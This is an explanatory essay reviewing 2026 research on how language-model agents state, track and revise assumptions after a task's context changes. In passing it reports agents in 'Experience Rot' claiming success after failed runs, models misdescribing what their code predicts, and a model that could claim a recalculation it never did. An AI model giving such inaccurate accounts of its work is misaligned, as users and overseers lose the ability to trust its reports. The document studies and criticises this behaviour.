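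Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, counted stated assumptions. They asked 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models to write code for predicting outcomes in child welfare, healthcare and employment. The child-welfare task is to predict which children will be reported to a hotline again if the authorities don't investigate. In past investigations, families received services that may have prevented another report, so a predictor trained on data from every child could misclassify children who were helped as never having been at risk.

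One solution is to train only on children whom the authorities didn't investigate. In symbols,

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

Y(0) is the outcome without an investigation, Y is the recorded outcome, X stands for the recorded details of the child and the call, and T = 0 means there was no investigation. The first step is valid only if, among children with the same recorded details, the decision to investigate was unrelated to how they would have fared without it. This assumption, called conditional ignorability, fails if hotline workers reacted to something worrying in a call and nobody wrote it down. The code also needs some children without an investigation for every combination of details on which it makes predictions. The agency's staff are far more likely than the model to know whether these assumptions hold.

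Under one of seven prompts, the user told the model to train only on the cases without an intervention but didn't mention these assumptions. Nearly every model followed the instruction. Among responses with suitable code, the six models tested in August named a key assumption in 13 of 534 (2.4%), and the five newer ones tested in September did so in 95 of 450 (21.1%). The newer models varied widely. Each figure here is out of 30 responses:

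| Model | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 8 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 named an assumption in 29 of 30 child-welfare responses but rarely did so in the other two fields, where the code depends on the same kind of assumption. GPT-6 Astra named assumptions most often in a field where Opus rarely did. Opus's child-welfare result is therefore not evidence that it generally states its assumptions. The counting was also lenient, because a response counted even if it named only one of the required assumptions.

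The prompt mattered as much as the model, so how often a model names an assumption under one prompt is a poor guide to how often it will under another. One prompt explained how people would use the predictions and that intervention might affect the outcome, but left the method to the model. With that prompt, the newer models named an assumption in 96% of the child-welfare responses that adjusted for past decisions, 63% of those in healthcare and 58% of those in employment. With no guidance at all, they chose a suitable method in 117 employment responses but named an assumption in only seven of these. Models may be more likely to explain the conditions behind a method they chose than behind one the user dictated, but they often left those conditions out even when they chose the method themselves.

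Some responses disclosed a problem without fixing it. With no guidance, 86 of the newer models' 150 child-welfare responses explained that past investigations affect the outcomes but didn't account for this in the code. Of these, 63 also warned that their predictions didn't represent the risk without an investigation, which a careful reader could act on. The earlier models more often misdescribed what they predicted. Under prompts that described the setting, 8.1% of their responses made a misleading claim to predict the intended outcome, nearly always because the code predicted something else.

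### Asking for confidence instead

Zhang and Coston also asked the six earlier models how confident they were that their choice of training data avoided the distortion caused by past investigations. The questions covered 1,260 child-welfare responses in total. Each model answered twice about each of its own responses, once with a percentage and once with a category such as "somewhat confident". Both versions of the question let the model answer that its approach didn't attempt to avoid the distortion.

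When asked for a percentage, models chose that option for 306 of 410 responses with unsuitable code, compared with 104 of 830 with suitable code. Asking directly about the weak point therefore produced useful information, but the person asking has to know where the weak point is. In 331 cases, the model chose this option when asked for a percentage but gave a confidence category when asked for one about the same code. The reverse happened four times. The two questions differed slightly in wording as well as in scale, and the experiment didn't measure calibration.

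Users may also accept an assumption they could have challenged. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study from Anthropic in which expert analysts followed their agent's preference in 86% of choices about things like outcome measures and comparison methods. The researchers had assigned those preferences at random, so the analysts' agreement didn't show that the agent had chosen well.

### When something does change

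Tests that change something during a task reveal more about stale assumptions, but they mostly measure whether the agent succeeds. *SWE-Shift* (2026) changes the tools, evidence or constraints after a coding agent has started work. All 17 systems scored 0% both when a tool or session changed and when evidence went out of date. When a hidden fact or constraint became visible, the best scores were 16.2% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 14.9% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores don't show whether a failing agent told the user, for example, "I assumed that the earlier test results still applied," which would make the failure much easier to repair.

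An agent that states the new requirement correctly may still not have removed the old one. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) tests for this with requests that have more than one reasonable interpretation. A later message settles which one the user means, and the researchers check the final answer for traces of the interpretation that message ruled out. In code, an early assumption can become part of an interface or data structure, where someone who reads only the model's explanation wouldn't see it.

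In an example from *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated world that keeps changing, Claude Opus 5 gives an explanation that contains outdated assumptions. The task is to choose a restaurant for a group dinner. At 11:14, the model checks The Buttery, which meets the group's requirements. It then moves the simulated clock forward to 12:30 and recommends The Buttery without checking again. By then, The Buttery has closed, and Priya, a member of the group, has dropped her request for vegetarian food. The model's explanation is still based on The Buttery being able to host the dinner and on another restaurant, Bill's, being unsuitable because it lacks vegetarian food.

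This single case doesn't show how often such explanations go out of date, but it does show that noticing an outdated one can depend on what the reader already knows. Priya could see that the reason for excluding Bill's no longer applied. The group might not know that The Buttery had closed, and a confident explanation would give them little reason to check.

The case also shows that a settled claim can become open again, which Zhao and colleagues' standard leaves implicit. At 11:14, the agent's evidence supported The Buttery, but by 12:30 the same evidence was compatible with the restaurant being open or closed. The agent needed to check again before recommending it, or at least to tell the group that it had last checked at 11:14.

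## Practices that help users and models recover from a change

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how their models should handle assumptions and uncertainty. Under the versions of OpenAI's Model Spec published in 2025, a model should look for unstated assumptions that could significantly affect its answer and settle them itself where it can, for example by reading a file. Otherwise, it should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the burden of a question, and usually go ahead while noting its key assumptions. It should express uncertainty when that would affect what the user does, normally in ordinary language, with percentages only on request. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot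 of time on long autonomous tasks, Claude can instead, for example, make its choices clear and reversible while it keeps working.

Stating an assumption once isn't enough on a long task. If the context changes an hour later, the user or the model has to find the assumption again, along with everything that depends on it.

### Keeping a record of assumptions

Assumption-flagging can be a procedure with four steps:

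1. Record each assumption, with at least one realistic alternative.
2. Link it to the parts of the work that depend on it.
3. When something changes, go through the whole record, including the assumptions that nobody mentioned.
4. Revise the affected parts, then check that the whole still fits together.

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) describes a system for code that covers most of this. The system counts something as an implicit assumption if the request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and an alternative would also satisfy the request but make the program behave differently. For example, a sales program that reads dates as day-first makes an implicit assumption if the user hasn't specified the file's date format.

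Even short programs contain several assumptions that the request doesn't specify. For example, when asked for two numbers in a list that add up to a target, GPT-4o wrote a seven-line solution that returns the numbers' positions instead of the numbers themselves, stops at the first pair it finds, returns an empty list if there is none, and uses extra memory to save time.

Wu sorts such assumptions into six categories and gives the share of 180 test tasks in which each one occurs:

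| Category | Example | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | The list is never empty | 86% |
| Error policy | No answer means an empty list, with no error message | 81% |
| Performance | Speed matters more than memory | 76% |
| Data format | The user wants positions | 75% |
| Persistence | Data can stay in memory without a database | 4% |
| Security | An outdated method of protecting passwords is acceptable | 3% |

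The paper describes the code and the list of assumptions as a joint output, but the tested system separately prompts a model with the request and the finished code to list every decision the request didn't require. The record for each decision contains a description, a category, a reason, alternatives and a severity. Because the model works from the finished code, the list describes what the program does and can't just repeat an outdated explanation. The stated reason is only a guess, though, since the code doesn't show why the model made that choice.

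### How complete is the record?

The main result is an F1 score of 0.816 for a pair of open models working together. F1 combines precision (the share of reported assumptions that are right) with recall (the share of the reference list that the system finds), and 1 is perfect. But this version of the score compares only categories, so if the reference list has an error-policy assumption for a task, any error-policy assumption counts as a match.

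That is a very easy test. A program that never read the code, and reported one assumption from each of the four common categories every time, would make 720 guesses. From the shares in the table, about 572 of them would match, and the reference list has 676 entries, so its F1 would be

2 × 572 / (720 + 676) = 0.82.

So the score of 0.816 is not evidence that the system can find assumptions. The stricter score, which also requires the description to match, is more informative, and the same pair of models reached 0.66 on it. GPT-4o scored 0.81, but it had written the reference list itself. Two developers checked the list for 30 of the tasks and accepted nearly all of its entries. They judged only the listed entries, so assumptions that GPT-4o had overlooked could still be missing.

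The system links an assumption to the code by searching for words from the assumption's description, then narrowing the match to the smallest suitable piece of the program. On the tasks the developers checked, this method found the right lines for 57% of assumptions, compared with 61% for a plain word search and 64% for asking a language model to find the lines.

These rates multiply, so a system that records two in three assumptions and links two in three of those to the right lines has a usable link for only 44% of all assumptions. A user who changes something and sees no linked passage can't assume that nothing else is affected.

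### Revising only the affected parts

Wu also tested revision by having the software replace each task's most severe assumption with the first listed alternative. GPT-4o then rewrote only the lines linked to that assumption, with five lines of context on either side. This table compares this method with three simpler ones. The amount of change runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

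| Method | Change to the code | Programs that compile |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the linked lines only | 0.244 | 83.3% |
| Give the model the whole program to edit | 0.306 | 100% |
| Generate the program again | 0.549 | 100% |
| Rewrite the request and start over | 0.574 | 100% |

The narrow rewrite changed the least code, but it broke one program in six. Most failures involved cascading edits, where revising one assumption invalidates another. In the paper's example, a login program switches to a stronger method of protecting passwords. The lines that handle a wrong password were written for the old method and weren't part of the requested change, so they are incompatible with the new one.

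Letting the model edit the whole program seems the better choice, since it changed only slightly more code and every program it produced compiled. The model can still use the record to work out what to look for. But a program can compile and still be wrong, for example by counting a March sale in April. The study didn't include tests of the revised programs, and it didn't measure whether developers shown a list of assumptions notice the wrong one or whether anyone's confidence becomes better calibrated.

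### Requirements and household agents

Software requirements can also contain unstated assumptions. *HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) describes a system that looks for them in sentences such as "Doctors can update patient records quickly". The system picks out the vague word, uses a language model to state the assumption that might be behind it (for example, that an update takes no more than half a second), and offers the analyst several specific versions. The analyst chooses one or writes another, and the system inserts it into the sentence.

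Here a person confirms each assumption before anyone builds on it, whereas with *AssumptionMiner* this happens only after the code exists. The system reached an F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.62 for a language model given a plain prompt. Singh and colleagues call their reference annotations manual, but they describe a language model producing them, so the score may partly measure agreement between language models.

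The system is also likely to flag too much. It flags every word whose uncertainty score is at least 60% of the highest score in the same sentence. The highest-scoring word always meets that threshold, so even a clear requirement gets at least one flag.

The last step shows why revision needs more than substitution. In a published sample, the original sentence says that administrators manage staff schedules regularly. With the analyst's answers inserted, it says that they "update at least 95% of staff schedules staff schedules regularly". Each answer may have been sensible, but the resulting sentence was not checked.

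An agent can also use its assumptions to decide what to do next, without showing them to anyone. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, did this with simulated household agents that work in pairs and see only part of the house. When one of these agents reasons about where to find a cupcake, it tends to justify each possible action with a separate guess: the living room may have one, or its partner Bob may know. The method arranges these guesses in a tree, where each branch makes a guess true or false and ends in an action. It scores each branch as

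U = L · G − λC

L is the estimated likelihood of the branch, G is how much the action would help if the branch is true, C is the penalty for walking or sending a message, and λ sets how much that penalty matters. In a made-up example, searching the living room has L = 0.4, G = 0.9 and C = 0.2, and asking Bob has L = 0.5, G = 0.6 and C = 0.1. With λ = 1, searching scores 0.16 and asking scores 0.20, so the agent asks Bob.

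Asking is thus one of several possible actions, and it has a downside. With GPT-4o mini, pairs of agents finished their tasks in 43 steps and sent 1.7 messages on average, while the best of four earlier methods took 47 steps and sent six messages. In a study with 12 people, participants preferred this agent to one that never communicated and to one that sent a message before every action. They found the silent agent's intentions unclear, and the constant messages disrupted their work.

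The agent makes its estimates from its latest observations, so an assumption can lose its influence without anybody reporting a change, which is an advantage over a written list that nobody reopens. However, the score treats each branch separately, so an action that would help somewhat in several branches can lose to one that helps a lot in a single branch, even if the first is the better choice overall. The experiments measure how quickly the agents finish, so they don't show whether the estimated likelihoods are calibrated. The human partner never sees the tree, though they might know that a guess in it is wrong.

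### Deciding when to ask

A model that asks the user a question gets information before it acts, instead of after the user has read through a list. But it first has to recognise that it is unsure about the request. A question helps if an agent reports 50% confidence because the user hasn't said which colour shirt they want, but not if the reason is that a thousand shirts match the description and the right one is hard to find.

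In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent separately report its confidence that the next action will make progress and its uncertainty about the request at every step. Request uncertainty is 0 if the request allows exactly one interpretation, 0.5 if at least one detail is open, and 1 if crucial details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent must ask for clarification before doing anything else.

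He tested this with five models on household tasks and in a simulated online shop, after removing details from half of the requests. Agents that asked about an incomplete request received the full version. On the household tasks, the average F1 for asking at the right time was 73% higher than for agents that reported a single confidence figure.

The improvement is real, but the scores are still low. An agent that asked about every request would catch every incomplete one, and half of its questions would be justified, for an F1 of 0.67. Matsnev's agents averaged 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on the shopping tasks. GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the incomplete shopping requests. It was more useful on the household tasks, where it asked about half of the incomplete requests and 94% of its questions were justified, compared with 50% for an agent that always asks.

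The extra figure may also lower the success rate. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, success fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, which Matsnev attributes to agents debating whether the request was complete instead of solving the task. A difference this small could partly be chance. Separating the two kinds of doubt didn't make the agents' confidence in their actions reliable. GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks with every method, and its expected calibration error was between 0.24 and 0.66.

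In these tests, the requests lacked details from the start. But the agent reassesses the request at every step, so the same figure could in principle rise after an unclear correction such as "use the new period instead".

### Choosing the question

Information theory offers a way to compare possible questions. Suppose the user says only that a report should cover a different quarter, and all four quarters of last year are equally likely. The uncertainty is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits. "Is it in the second half of the year?" leaves two possibilities, or 1 bit, so it gains 1 bit. "Which quarter?" gains both bits. "Shall I use the correct period?" gains nothing. In general, the expected information gain of a question Q is

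H(G | x) − E[H(G | x, Q, A)]

where G is the user's goal, x is the conversation so far, A is the answer, H measures uncertainty, and E averages over the answers the user might give.

With open-ended goals, nobody can list all the possibilities, so Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use a substitute for training. They know the user's true goal G\*, written out as L tokens, and measure how much more probable the exchange makes it:

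R = (1/L) · [log P(G\* | x, Q, A) − log P(G\* | x)]

The model gets a positive reward for a question that brings out a useful detail, zero for asking nothing, and a negative reward for an exchange that only distracts it. It therefore learns not to ask when it has no useful question. The simulated user reveals details only in reply to specific questions, because otherwise the model could get the reward by asking for "any further information".

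In one paper, a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to ask questions on behalf of other agents in simulated customer service. It asked an average of 1.2 questions per task, and the average success rate across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.0%. (The paper gives 27.3%, but its results for the five agents average 27.0%.) A larger model without this training asked more than twice as many questions and lowered success slightly. When another model's opinion of the questions replaced the training reward, success in the airline tasks fell from 14.3% to 8.0%.

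As Deng and colleagues increased the number of questions allowed, one agent's success rate climbed from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. In another comparison, that agent succeeded on only 18% of tasks even when it got all the user's details at the start, so missing details explained only a small part of its failures. The airline tests contain just 50 tasks, so a single task changes the result by two percentage points.

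The bigger limitation for context shifts is that the user's goal never changes during training. A question like "Do you still want the black ones?" can earn a reward only if it helps reveal a goal the user had from the start. The training therefore doesn't specifically reward a model for checking whether an old answer still holds.

### What questions do to the person answering

Clarifying questions can improve an answer but also make the user less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip to New York. Half of the participants first answered two clarifying questions. Each person then received three recommendations, two of which broke one of the requirements stated in the task.

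In one task, a smart lock had to be installed within a week. The related question was whether the person wanted to install it themselves or have someone do it. A faulty recommendation could follow that preference exactly and still miss the deadline. Anyone could notice this by comparing the recommendation with the task, without outside knowledge.

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations, wrote fewer follow-up requests, and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher. They were more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered, so the questions seem to have drawn attention away from those parts.

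The recommendations were based on people's answers, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of answering questions from the effect of getting a better-fitting recommendation. Accepting a correct recommendation unchanged is sensible, but accepting more faulty ones is a harm that satisfaction ratings don't measure. The researchers planted all the mistakes, so the results don't show whether people who answer questions make worse decisions overall. Users who check less carefully could still be better off if the questions prevent enough of the assistant's mistakes.

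When a model asks the user a question after a change, the question is usually about what changed. A user who has just confirmed the new reporting period may check the rest of the report less carefully, especially the passages about dates.

### A report whose period changes

Suppose a model is halfway through a sales report for April to June 2026 when the user writes, "Sorry, this should cover July to September." The model has been keeping a record of its assumptions:

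| Assumption | Parts that depend on it | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The report covers April to June | Title, sales total, chart | False |
| The comparison is with January to March | Growth figure, paragraph that credits Easter for the rise | False, though the user didn't mention it |
| The ledger is complete for the period | Sales total, shown without a warning | Unknown until the model looks |
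| The figures leave out sales tax | Every amount | Still true |

The ledger is the easiest item to miss because nobody mentioned it and it was complete for June. The September ledger may be incomplete, since those accounts may still be open.

A poor message would be:

> I've updated the report to cover July to September. Everything now reflects the new period.

The user can't tell from the message what the model changed. The message is also false if the staffing section still gives the number of employees on 30 June.

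A better message would be:

> I had assumed the report covered April to June. For July to September, I replaced the sales total (now £4.2 million) and the chart, and removed the paragraph about Easter. Growth is now 8% over the £3.9 million for April to June. I recalculated both totals from the ledger. I have not updated the staffing section, which still shows 30 June. September's returns are not in the ledger yet. If returns take 1% off the total, as they did last quarter, growth would fall to about 7%. I assumed you want to compare with the previous quarter, not the same quarter last year.

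This message is longer, but the user can act on nearly every sentence. They may know that September's returns were unusually high, or that the board always compares with the year before. The message also identifies which figures are uncertain, which a single confidence level for the whole report couldn't do.

The message is reliable only if the model did the work it reports. A model can write "I recalculated both totals" without having done so, and the agents in *Experience Rot* reported success after nearly every failed run. Software can reduce this risk by taking the list of checks from the log of tool calls instead of the model's own account.

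The model could also have stopped to ask which comparison the user wants. Whether it should ask depends on how likely a wrong guess is and how much harm it would do. If there is a 20% chance that the guess is wrong and correcting it takes ten minutes, going ahead loses two minutes on average, which is less than the five minutes the user would lose to an interruption. If the report goes straight to investors, a wrong guess does far more harm, and the model should ask first. An overconfident model will underestimate the chance of a wrong guess and ask too rarely. If the model states its assumption, this estimate matters less, because the user can correct a wrong guess before anyone else reads the report.

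### Flagging, asking, checking or restarting

Each practice deals with a different kind of change:

| Practice | Changes it can catch | Changes it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging assumptions | Those the user knows about and can match to an item on the list | Those that nobody has noticed, and anything left off the list | The user's attention |
| Asking | A new or unclear goal, and facts the user knows | Facts the user doesn't know, such as a renamed field in a tool | Waiting, interruption and possibly less careful reading afterwards |
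| Checking | Changes in tools, files and records that leave something to read | Changes in what the user wants | Extra steps on every task, including those where nothing changed |
| Restarting | None, but it clears out old reasoning and answers after a known change | Those that nobody has noticed | The work already done |

Flagging a change takes the least effort, but it can't reveal a change that the model hasn't noticed. It helps only if the user knows about the change, and most calendar users wouldn't know that the service had renamed a field.

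The agent has to check for a change like that. In *Experience Rot*, reading back the stored result caught many such mistakes but more than doubled the number of model calls. Doing this after every step would be wasteful on most tasks. It makes more sense before an action that can't be undone, or for facts that go out of date quickly, such as a restaurant's opening hours or the state of a ledger. In those cases, the agent can follow the standard Zhao and colleagues propose, which is to look, ask, or disclose while the user can still object.

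An agent can't find out from its tools that the user's preferences have changed, so it has to ask about them or flag that they may have changed. But a user who is asked how much of the ledger is done may only be guessing.

If a correction appears to come from the user but might not, software outside the model should check its source, because a sentence saying that the user wrote it doesn't prove that they did.

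Restarting makes sense once somebody knows what has changed and the old material keeps interfering. It works best when the user puts all the current details in a single message, which also gives them a chance to notice an outdated one. If that message repeats an outdated assumption, the new attempt starts with the same mistake, without the earlier conversation in which someone might have spotted it. Restarting automatically when the agent's final confidence is low doesn't help with changes it hasn't noticed.

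In the reporting example, the model could check whether September is complete with one request to the ledger. This would take a few seconds, and the user may not know the answer. The ledger doesn't record whether the board prefers to compare with last year, so the model would still have to ask or state what it assumed.
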